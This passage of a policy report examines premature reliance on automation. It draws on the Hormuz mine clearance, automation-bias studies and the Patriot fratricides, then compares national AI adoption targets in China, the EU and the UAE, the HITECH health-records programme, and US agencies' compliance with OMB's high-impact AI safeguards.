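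Before the mine clearance got far, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that wargames suggested uncrewed systems could clear the Strait of Hormuz within weeks if nobody interfered (Dee, 2026, *Unmanned MCM systems could help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz*). American forces started in April and declared the two main routes clear on August 28, more than four months later (Slayton, 2026, *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). A British minehunting force had arrived in June (Schuler, 2026, *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East*).

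Uncrewed boats and underwater craft searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found something suspicious, divers could attach an explosive charge to it, or a robotic craft could destroy it. The teams worked mostly at night and had no reported casualties, according to *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation. The International Maritime Organization estimated there were about 80 mines.

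Robots were clearly useful in this operation, and the Navy has since ordered more underwater drones, as The Jerusalem Post reports in *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. But it is unclear how much the littoral combat ships contributed. The slow pace doesn't prove that their equipment failed, because Iran was still a threat, and the wargames were based on the assumption that it would no longer be one.

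This is the closest case so far to premature reliance. The Navy gave up its Avenger minesweepers in the region where it was most likely to need them, when its sweep gear had failed a test and the effectiveness of the rest was unknown. Divers, distant ships and allies reduced the consequences. However, no deployment target caused the decision. The Avengers were old and expensive to keep, and the Navy's shipbuilding plan called for retiring them.

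### Trusting a machine too much

Psychologists distinguish two ways people over-trust machines. Automation complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants, usually because other work competes for attention. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than the other evidence justifies. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow advice they could have seen was bad.

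In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a simple flight simulation to show that people can become complacent about automation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic monitor watched the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught 33 percent of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them. This suggests a risk in the plan to have one soldier control several drones, since each added drone takes attention away from the rest.

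Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the machine. If a machine is right 90 percent of the time and its operator catches 82 percent of its errors, about 1.8 percent of all cases go wrong. If engineers then halve the machine's error rate but the operator relaxes and catches only 33 percent of the errors, about 3.4 percent of cases go wrong.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in a flight simulation in 1999. Some students had a computer that prompted them when they needed to act, and others had only their gauges, which the experimenters had described as completely reliable. On six occasions the computer gave no prompt for an event. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59 percent of these events, compared with 97 percent for those without it. On six other occasions the computer gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it about 65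 percent of the time even though the gauges contradicted it.

Professionals make the same mistakes. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using advice they were told came from an AI system. The advice was correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
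|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The study included only five experts, and the researchers chose the errors, so the figures don't measure how often a real AI system misleads doctors.

In an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with or without advice from a person or an AI. People with almost no knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. People's willingness to change their answer also depended on whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly trained and tested. The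 participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so soldiers might behave differently. Still, the findings on AI knowledge suggest that a brief introductory course could leave people more trusting than no course.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three aircrew died after soldiers trusted the Patriot air defence system's identification of aircraft. Patriot is an American system that can identify targets and fire at them with little human involvement. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto it, but nobody was hurt.

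The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot had classified the plane as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and the plane's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew was working without its usual communications and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Its training had focused on recognising threats and included little on false alarms.

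The F/A-18 appeared on the Patriot system as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered launchers readied in case the threat was real. One battery was in automatic mode, so readying its launchers was enough for it to fire.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its investigation in 2005. It called Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed hits and one probable. The board traced the shootings of aircraft to three shortcomings:

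- The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio worked poorly. Exercises had revealed this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot crews had little information from other radars and aircraft about what was in the sky around them.
- Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army trained its crews to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow, but Iraq never launched one.

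Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that period. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew that had seen the system perform well against missiles could easily have been unaware of this. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new displays, software and training.

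No deployment quota caused the Patriot shootings. The system had been in service since the 1980s, and the Army sent it to Iraq to stop missiles. The case is evidence only about how people use an automated system once they have it. It shows that a long service record can encourage misplaced trust, because Patriot's crews faced conditions in which the system had received little testing.

### Refusing to use a machine

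People also make the opposite mistake and abandon machines that would have helped them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In several of their experiments, volunteers chose whether to base a cash bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a person.

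Mary Dzindolet and colleagues got a similar result in 2003 with people looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. The volunteers at first trusted an automatic detector, then distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was more accurate than they were. Explaining why the detector might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

Whether people over-trust a machine or reject it seems to depend a good deal on whether they can see it fail. Crews won't over-trust a minehunter that has to be towed home, but they might over-trust a sonar that misses mines, because they learn of a miss only if a ship hits the mine. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that mistakes on tasks people find easy are especially damaging to trust. People who see such mistakes conclude that the machine must be even worse at hard tasks.

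Reliance also depends on control and workload. In a later study, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A busy operator has less time to notice errors. Someone with no other way to do the job can't reject the machine, and for the same reason people may keep using an AI tool they distrust if their employer requires it.

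A rushed deployment can lead soldiers to rely on a system too little or too much. Soldiers who receive a drone that crashes every few hours will probably put it away and may ignore the improved version a year later. They are more likely to trust a drone that nearly always flies well but sometimes misidentifies a vehicle, and to do so before anyone has measured how often it makes that mistake.

### Keeping a way back

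The most direct safeguard is to keep the old system until the new one has been shown to work. Congress required this in 2022 for the Navy's mine-hunting dolphins and sea lions. Under the U.S. Code, the Navy can't wind down the animals' work until it has identified a replacement, declared it operational and deployed enough of it to meet every requirement the animals now meet, and the director of operational testing has to agree.

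This rule is strict about quantity but lets the Navy itself decide when a system is operational, and the inspector general found that the Navy had done so improperly for three mine systems. Requiring systems to pass an operational test would be safer. The Navy objects to the burden of such rules. Vice Admiral William Merz, then its top requirements officer, told an audience that certifying a replacement for each capability would be too complex, according to Inside Defense, and the Navy proposed to cover them all in a single plan. A single plan is easier to write, but a strong system in one part of it can hide a weak one in another.

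A fallback also has to be usable. Minesweepers without trained crews, or doctors who haven't read an X-ray unaided for years, are little help in an emergency. To keep a fallback usable, somebody has to schedule and fund regular work without the automation.

Another safeguard is to give the machine only tasks where its errors are tolerable. In the Strait of Hormuz, a robot that mistook a rock for a mine wasted some of a diver's time. A Patriot crew could allow automatic fire during a large missile attack and require a person's approval at other times. Such limits need checking, because busy people tend to give a machine more duties once it has done well for a while.

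In a staged handover, the old and new systems work side by side, and the new one takes over more of the job as evidence accumulates. A navy could lay dummy mines in a practice channel without telling the sonar's operators where they are. If the sonar found 59 out of 59 in realistic conditions, the navy could be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 95 percent of such mines. The sonar could then search quiet waters alone while a minesweeper continued to check the busiest routes.

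Planted errors can also help with complacency. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners regularly have something to find. A commander could similarly plant false entries in an automated target list, provided nobody could act on them by accident.

These safeguards allow a fixed deadline for fielding new equipment, as long as the date for giving up the old equipment depends on how well the new equipment performs. The Navy could have sent its three littoral combat ships to Bahrain on schedule in 2025 and kept two Avengers there until the uncrewed sweep boat met its availability requirement. It would have had to pay for crews and spare parts for two ships more than 30 years old.

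## How national AI adoption goals work

Several governments have set national goals for AI use, each with a percentage and a year, much as Congress did for uncrewed vehicles in 2000. These governments usually do not control when AI is introduced or when the old way of working ends. Companies and hospitals decide what to install and whether to keep the people who did the work before. The US Navy, by contrast, chose both the date for its new mine-hunting ships and the date for retiring the old ones.

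Most national AI adoption goals concern software that people can already buy. The main obstacle to the Army's one-third goal was that the uncrewed tanks never arrived, but this also protected the Army from depending on them. A hospital doesn't have that protection, because it can install a chatbot this week.

### China's AI Plus guideline

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, better known as the AI Plus guideline. The guideline aims to raise the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables.

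The State Council doesn't define the 70 percent penetration rate. It could refer to people, households, firms or products sold, and it is unclear whether a smart watch counts the same as an agent that files a company's taxes. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, points out that the timeline is tight but there is no guidance on how to measure penetration.

Whether a place meets the 2027 goal depends heavily on how penetration is defined. In a town of 100 adults, 80 might own a phone with an AI assistant, 45 might have used the assistant last month, and six might have let an agent complete a task, such as booking a train, by itself. The town's penetration rate could therefore be 80, 45 or 6 percent. It has already met the goal if owning an assistant counts, but if only letting an agent complete a task counts, it would have to hand far more decisions to software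 within two years.

In an official survey, the China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37 percent of the population. This is only a rough starting point for measuring progress toward the 70 percent target, because the survey counted people who use tools such as chatbots and the target could mean something else. Without the State Council's formula, even a 2026 survey of this kind couldn't show how close China is to the target.

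It is also unclear how committed Beijing is to the 2027 adoption rate. Chinese five-year plans distinguish "binding" targets, which officials must meet, from "expected" ones, which the government hopes markets will reach. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the government reposted in English, describes the rate as "expected". The guideline sets no penalty for missing the target.

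### From Beijing to the provinces

The State Council addressed the guideline to every provincial government and central ministry. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, coordinates the work. Each region and department is supposed to adapt it to local conditions.

Ministries then wrote plans for their own fields. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a commitment to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". The NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued a similar plan for energy, and there is also one for education.

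The guideline sets no separate target for state-owned firms. It calls only for better evaluation and risk management of state investments in AI, so any pressure on these firms to adopt AI would have to come from the ministries and local governments that supervise them.

Provincial officials have to report something even when the penetration rate is undefined, which gives them some freedom. If they can't calculate the rate, they can count pilot projects and benchmark enterprises instead. Some of those projects may exist mainly for the report, though others may be useful. In July 2025, a month before the guideline, China's leader Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He was worried about duplication and waste, which are different problems from relying on unproven software.

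The United States Studies Centre makes the favourable case that, despite mixed results in aviation and computer chips, an earlier Chinese industrial plan greatly expanded the country's manufacturing, partly because Beijing can keep a policy going for many years. A company deciding whether to build AI tools for factories has good reason to want assurance that a policy will last.

### Safety in the guideline

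In a section on safety, the State Council calls for work to prevent harm from false outputs, biased algorithms and models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. It also calls for assessment before problems occur, monitoring afterwards, and emergency response systems. It says government offices should introduce AI in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion".

The guideline also calls for better systems of "trial-and-error and fault tolerance". This could improve safety, because officials are more likely to report a failed pilot if they won't lose their jobs over it. It could also reduce safety if officials treat mistakes as a normal part of meeting the target and the people affected have no way to complain. The outcome depends on rules that ministries and provinces still have to write and apply.

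None of these provisions affects whether an agent counts toward the 70 percent. The State Council treats safety and penetration as separate aims, and it set a number and a date only for penetration. It could have required users to measure how often an agent makes mistakes before the agent counted.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The best-known example of haste in China came from hospitals. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful language model that anyone could download, modify and run for free. By February, close to 100 hospitals had announced plans to use AI models, including DeepSeek's, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reports that by early March at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models to diagnose patients and support medical decisions.

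That spring, a group of Chinese medical researchers warned in the American medical journal JAMA that DeepSeek's tendency to produce "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" could lead to substantial clinical risk. They also raised concerns about patients' privacy. The Wire China describes wider unease among experts about a chaotic rollout and about how to evaluate, test and monitor such a model in a hospital.

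Plausible mistakes are especially hard to catch, and the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience only partly protects doctors against them. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will catch a model's errors. It has to measure how the doctors and the model perform together, which takes longer than installing the software.

The favourable evidence is real but limited. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment in a medical informatics journal, credits the systems with a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. That could free a lot of nurses' time, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the follow-ups were correct. The press report in the AI Incident Database also describes a doctor who was furious when a patient used DeepSeek to question his treatment. He checked the medical guidelines and found that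 they had changed and he was wrong. A chatbot can be useful without being very reliable if someone checks its advice before acting on it, as the doctor did.

The State Council published the AI Plus target about half a year after the first 100 hospitals made their announcements, so the target can't explain the rush. The government had been promoting AI Plus as a slogan since March 2024, which may have encouraged the hospitals. The model was also free, and the researchers in JAMA mentioned pressure from social media. Caixin's *DeepSeek Integration Gives China's Health Care Stocks Shot In the Arm* (2025) describes a rally in the shares of medical AI companies, which gave those companies a reason to announce that they were using DeepSeek.

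The problem also exists outside China. A JAMA report led by Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh found AI in nearly every layer of health care but little evidence of its value in practice, according to Medical Economics (2025). Hospitals seem able to adopt AI ahead of the evidence even without a national adoption target.

It is also hard to tell how much the Chinese hospitals came to depend on the model. China has roughly 38,000 hospitals, so 300 is less than 1 percent of them, though the early adopters included many of the largest. The count of 300 would include a hospital where doctors occasionally consult a chatbot as well as one that has stopped requiring a second opinion. The critics showed that adoption outpaced testing, but not that hospitals had given up their old safeguards, which premature reliance requires.

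The guideline could still make matters worse. A hospital director who was hesitating in 2025 now faces a provincial government with a deadline and an AI Plus section on health that encourages assisted diagnosis. But the State Council asks for this expansion to be orderly, and hospitals have had more than a year to learn from the first adopters.

### Europe's 75 percent

The European Union's goal is older and much clearer. Under its Digital Decade programme, adopted in December 2022 (European Union, 2022), at least 75 percent of firms should use at least one of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. The law adds that firms should do so "in line with their business operations".

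In 2025, 63.2 percent of EU firms qualified. The European Commission, the EU's executive, forecasts that the share will reach 71.5 percent by 2030 and 75 percent in 2033 unless governments do more.

Only 20 percent of firms used AI, so 43.2 percent of all firms counted toward the target without using any. That is more than two-thirds of the firms that counted. A wholesaler that keeps its accounts in an online program counts the same as a bank that lets an algorithm approve loans.

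The Commission also compares AI use alone with the 75 percent target, though the law didn't require it to. By this stricter measure Europe is far behind. The Commission's ideal path required 39.1 percent of firms to use AI in 2025, almost twice the actual share, and the Commission doesn't expect the share to reach 75 percent before 2035. Most firms could meet the legal goal with ordinary office software, but meeting the stricter one would take a large increase in AI use. A government reading the Commission's charts could easily conclude that it has to hurry.

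### Did the European target raise AI use?

AI use has grown quickly since the EU set the target, from 7.7 percent of firms in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). Growth has continued in Finland, where the share of firms using AI rose by 17 percentage points in one year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

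The EU's target was probably not the main cause of the rise in AI adoption. The same law covers cloud computing, but the share of firms using it rose only from 34 to 46.7 percent over the same four years. If the target were driving AI adoption, AI and cloud use should have grown at more similar rates. The obvious difference is that AI products improved enormously after the release of ChatGPT, two weeks before the EU adopted its programme.

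The programme's powers are also weak. It does not require firms to use AI. Each country must write a roadmap, and the Commission reports on progress every year. If a country falls far behind, the Commission or the country may start a "structured dialogue", which ends in conclusions that both sides agree on. Countries acted on 64 percent of the Commission's 186 recommendations in 2025, but made significant policy changes in response to only 11 percent.

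The EU can also revise its targets. The 2022 law required a review of them by June 2026. The Commission now plans the review for later in the year, and it may change the numbers. Congress did not require such a review in section 220, which set the one-third goal.

### What European firms do with AI

European firms mostly use cloud services and AI for modest purposes. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) shows that 85 percent of firms that buy cloud services use them for email. The most common use of AI is analysing written text, which 12 percent of all firms do. Ten percent use it to generate images, video or sound.

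A survey from October 2026 comes closer to measuring reliance. Among small and medium-sized companies, 42 percent used AI or software that helps managers organise work, but most described their use as limited and experimental. Only 2 percent fully automate decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). A country could therefore raise its adoption rate substantially before many firms depended on AI for anything important.

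Among firms that considered AI and decided against it, 71 percent told Eurostat that they lacked the expertise, 53 percent were unsure of the legal consequences and 49 percent worried about data protection. The Commission treats these answers as barriers to remove. In terms of reliability, they are often good reasons to wait, since a firm where nobody understands AI can't tell when the system is wrong.

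To remove barriers to AI adoption, the European Commission funds a network of advice centres where small firms can "test before invest", which encourages testing along with adoption. But it also wants governments to follow an "AI-first principle" where appropriate, and many countries are late in designating the authorities responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act. As far as the Commission knew, only 10 of the 27 had done so by April 2026. Many European governments are therefore encouraging firms to use AI before appointing the authorities that will check the riskier systems.

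### Half of a government's services

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the goal most like Congress's. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office. The goal sets a percentage and a deadline, and unlike the Chinese and European goals, it applies to work that the government controls.

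Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* describes systems that will manage operations and make improvements "without human intervention". The UAE government intends to redesign its procedures around these systems, so the old procedures may not be kept alongside the new ones.

Ministers and agency heads have a personal stake in the result. Business Today's *World's first AI-run government?* (2026) lists three measures the government will use to judge their performance: speed of adoption, quality of implementation, and the ability to redesign work using AI. Quality is harder to measure than speed, particularly in the first months, when few people have had time to discover and appeal against a wrong decision. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that officials in this position will favour speed unless somebody also measures errors carefully.

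It is also unclear whether "half" refers to services or applications. If ten of a ministry's 100 services handle 90 percent of all applications, the ministry could automate 50 of the others and reach its target while changing less than a tenth of its work. Rarely used services are also the hardest to test, so this approach is less cautious than it sounds. Showing 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence takes 299 cases without an error. A service with 60 applications a year would need about five years to produce that many, while the busiest service might need only a morning.

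A better measure would be the share of applications that agents handle correctly. It would push the ministry toward common, simple requests, such as licence renewals, where testers can collect evidence quickly and mistakes are usually easy to reverse.

The government has started with some care. The first four agents work in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The Government of Dubai says the procurement agent supports the existing team and the tax agent improves data verification and the review of tax files. The Dubai Media Office reports that the cabinet has approved a list of federal services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 employees. In August 2026 more than 100 officials met to begin scheduled delivery, under the principle "human leads, AI enables" (Noqta (2026)).

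That principle is hard to reconcile with systems that work without human intervention. Perhaps officials will set the rules and AI agents will handle individual cases. This can work well for a licence renewal. But in a tax audit, an official who only sets the rules won't notice if the agent misreads a company's accounts, and the company will have to prove the mistake.

There is a reasonable case for the target. The UAE has been moving government services online for about 20 years, so it already has much of the data and software that agents need. Like ministries elsewhere, its ministries resist change, and a vague instruction to explore AI would probably lead to only a few pilot projects. Because the government runs the services, it can keep human staff in place until an agent works reliably, and it can move the deadline if the agents perform poorly. Nobody yet knows whether it will do either,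 since delivery began only a few months ago.

### What happened with electronic health records

All these AI goals are too recent to show long-term results. The best precedent is the HITECH Act, a 2009 American law that paid hospitals to replace paper records with electronic ones. The technology was ordinary software with little autonomy, but the policy was much like today's goals in that the government wanted a whole industry to adopt a product quickly, believing that better care would follow.

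To receive the money, a hospital had to buy a certified system and show "meaningful use" of it. For instance, doctors had to enter a minimum share of their medication orders by computer. Payments began in 2011, and from 2015 the government cut what it paid hospitals that didn't comply.

In 2017, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha measured HITECH's effect on hospitals' adoption of electronic health records. They compared hospitals eligible for HITECH payments with hospitals that weren't, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports 4,268 eligible hospitals and 851 ineligible ones.

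| Average yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records | Before payments (2008–2010) | After (2011–2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Adoption accelerated in both groups, but by 7.9 percentage points a year more among eligible hospitals, according to Adler-Milstein and Jha's calculation from the unrounded figures. Over five years, that adds up to about 40 percent of eligible hospitals, or roughly 1,700. The government paid about $21 billion, or around $12 million for each additional hospital that adopted.

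This evidence is much better than any that exists for an AI target, but it has weaknesses, which Healthcare Innovation reports from the paper. The law also created a certification system and regional centres that helped hospitals with the technology, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the payments. Psychiatric hospitals may also have differed from general ones in ways that affected how fast they adopted the technology. Still, the payments very likely had some effect.

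The benefit to patients from this spending was much less certain. When the study came out, Jha wrote on Twitter that the hard part was now "using them to improve care" (Fierce Healthcare).

### Whether the records made patients safer

In 2018 Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein compared death rates among older patients at hospitals with more and fewer electronic functions, such as ordering drugs by computer. In 2008, when the study period began, each function a hospital already had was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points a year for each of them, so after a little over a year they were associated with lower death rates. Death rates also fell at hospitals that adopted new functions during the study.

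The researchers compared hospitals that had chosen their own systems, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of this. But the pattern makes sense, because staff have to learn a new system and engineers have to fix what goes wrong. It supports the argument for starting early, since the benefits came only with use. It also suggests that the first year is the worst time to remove a paper fallback, even though a hospital that has just paid for new software would like to stop paying for paper then.

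Certification did not guarantee that the systems worked well on real wards. David Classen and colleagues tested hospitals' ordering systems by having staff enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients. The systems gave adequate warnings for 54 percent of these orders in 2009 and 66 percent in 2018, after most of the money had been paid out. A doctor who relied on the computer to catch a dangerous order would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

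Tying payments to certification also gave software companies a reason to pass the test even if their products didn't meet the requirements. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a large seller of health records software, agreed to pay $155 million to settle a case brought by the US government. Prosecutors alleged that the company had programmed in only the drug codes it knew the certification test would use, instead of the full list of standard codes that the rules required. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

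If the allegation was true, this was an unusually pure case of Goodhart's law. If a government counts only systems that have passed a test toward its AI target, the test needs cases that the developers haven't seen, as in the Drone Dominance competitions.

### Five goals compared

The table sets these goals beside section 220.

| Goal | Is it binding? | What counts? | Does it require evidence of reliability? | Who bears the cost of failure? | Who checks? |
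|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 220 (US, 2000) | No, apart from one report | Uncrewed share of certain aircraft and ground vehicles | No | Taxpayers, and troops if the vehicles enter service | Nobody after the first report |
| AI Plus (China, 2025) | Provinces and ministries must act, but the guideline sets no penalty | "Penetration" of smart devices and agents, undefined | Not to count; it asks for risk assessment separately | Users, patients and firms | The NDRC coordinates |
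| Digital Decade (EU, 2022) | Governments must cooperate; firms need not | Firms using cloud, big data or AI | Not to count; the AI Act covers risky uses separately | Firms, their workers and customers | The Commission, yearly, using surveys |
| AI agents in government (UAE, 2026) | Ministers and agency heads answer for progress | Share of sectors, services and operations | Quality is one of three measures | Residents and businesses | The government itself |
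| Health records (US, 2009) | Voluntary, with payments and later penalties | Hospitals using certified systems in required ways | Certification of functions, but not of results for patients | Patients and hospitals | Certifiers and federal auditors |

Congress, the State Council and the EU each chose a number that can rise while reliability stays the same or falls. The AI goals resemble the one-third goal most closely in this respect. All three would answer that other laws cover reliability, which is true to some extent. American weapons have to go through operational tests regardless of section 220, and European banks have to obey the AI Act. This works as long as the people administering those other laws have enough staff and authority to keep up with the target.

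The goals differ more in who faces consequences for missing them. A missed target in section 220 or the EU programme has little effect on any particular official. In the UAE, a minister may receive a worse assessment, and in the American health programme, hospitals that missed the target lost money. Only these two programmes include some measure of quality, probably because a government that attaches rewards to a number has more reason to worry about how people will reach it. The health programme's experience suggests that such measures help but can be too easy to satisfy.

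### Using a chatbot and delegating a decision

A government can count someone who asks a chatbot for advice as the same kind of user as an office that lets an AI agent make decisions, even though the risks are very different.

Suppose an agency decides 200,000 benefit applications a year with software that is right 98 percent of the time. If officials use it as a chatbot and write each decision themselves, they get 4,000 wrong suggestions a year. If they catch half, the agency issues 2,000 wrong decisions. That is a serious problem, but the agency still has officials who know how to decide a case, and it could stop using the software immediately.

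If the agency lets the software decide, it sends out all 4,000 wrong decisions. It learns about some of them from applicants it wrongly refused, if they know how to appeal, but hears very little from people it paid by mistake. After a few years, it may also have lost the officials who could have taken over from the software.

The EU's goal mostly encourages using AI as a tool rather than delegating work to it. The survey in which 2 percent of firms fully automated decisions suggests that Europe is still at this stage. China's goal covers both kinds of use, since it counts AI phones as well as agents. The UAE's goal is the only one of the three that directly targets delegation, so it is the only one an agency might be unable to meet with harmless tools.

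Officials can go from consulting the software to delegating decisions to it without anyone announcing the change. An official who has accepted its last 500 suggestions may approve the next one without reading it. If half of the agency's officials work this way, the agency issues about 3,000 wrong decisions each year, and its adoption rate is still 100 percent.

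## How usage targets work inside agencies and companies

Employers can easily use usage figures in budget decisions and performance reviews because they can look up who logged in. An agency that reports 100 percent adoption will satisfy whoever asked for it, even if half its officials have stopped reading what they approve.

### The rules for American civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. In April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, sent agencies memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told them to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", publish strategies for wider use of AI, share data and code, and let officials at the lowest suitable level accept risks. He also required each agency to have a chief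 AI officer, whose duties include promoting adoption.

Vought didn't set an adoption target, since he didn't say what share of employees or services should use AI. His most demanding deadline was for safeguards. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put minimum practices in place for all "high-impact" uses, and they had to stop any that didn't comply.

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Examples include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets a federal benefit. For each such use the agency must:

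- test the system before deployment and plan for its risks;
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who didn't develop the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
- monitor the system for problems, including those caused by later changes;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate;
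- let users and the public send feedback.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the testing, monitoring and waiver rules carry over from the Biden administration. Vought set no maximum error rate. An agency needs a plan for switching off AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but it decides for itself what that level is.

Pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration, though Vought gave no maximum for either. The officer may also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary.

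The publicity is a real check, but the person who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports giving such conflicting tasks to different people, as Congress did when it set up a separate test office for weapons.

### What agencies did by the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results in April 2026, after its reporters contacted 28 agencies:

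| Agency | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one; reported pausing or ending every use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one and called its safeguards adequate, but hadn't finished its monitoring plan or independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had one deployed use that didn't yet meet every requirement; relabelled another as not high-impact |
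| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed uses as not high-impact |
| State | Retired one; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and didn't reply |

The deadline made several agencies stop or reconsider a system, so deadlines can encourage caution when they are tied to safeguards. But the agencies filled in these entries themselves, and a completed entry doesn't show that the test behind it was sound. A missing inventory doesn't prove that an agency broke the rules, either. Homeland Security, whose officers use an app to identify people from photographs, had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days.

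Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it shouldn't have needed a waiver because it had classified the tool as not high-impact.

Waivers are probably rare because relabelling is easier. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses across the civilian government, of which 12 percent, or roughly 430, were high-impact. Agencies listed another 110 uses in a category presumed to be high-impact but decided that these were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory at Brookings, found that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she considers extremely narrow.

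It also exempts systems that people may come to depend on without noticing. If an official signs every benefit decision, an agency can argue that the official's judgement is the principal basis, even if the official accepts nearly all of the software's suggestions. Vought tried to prevent this by stating that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But somebody would have to measure how often officials overrule the software to know whose judgement decides the cases.

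The total number of reported AI uses is a poor measure of adoption. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mostly because it began listing research projects, and that rise made up about a quarter of the government-wide increase. Totals can also leave out real use. The Small Business Administration was using AI by 2021 but, according to FedScoop, took years to publish the inventory that a 2022 law requires.

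GAO has found gaps in both the rules and the reporting. GAO urged agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. In separate work, it found that OMB's guidance doesn't fully address the risk of AI exposing private data.

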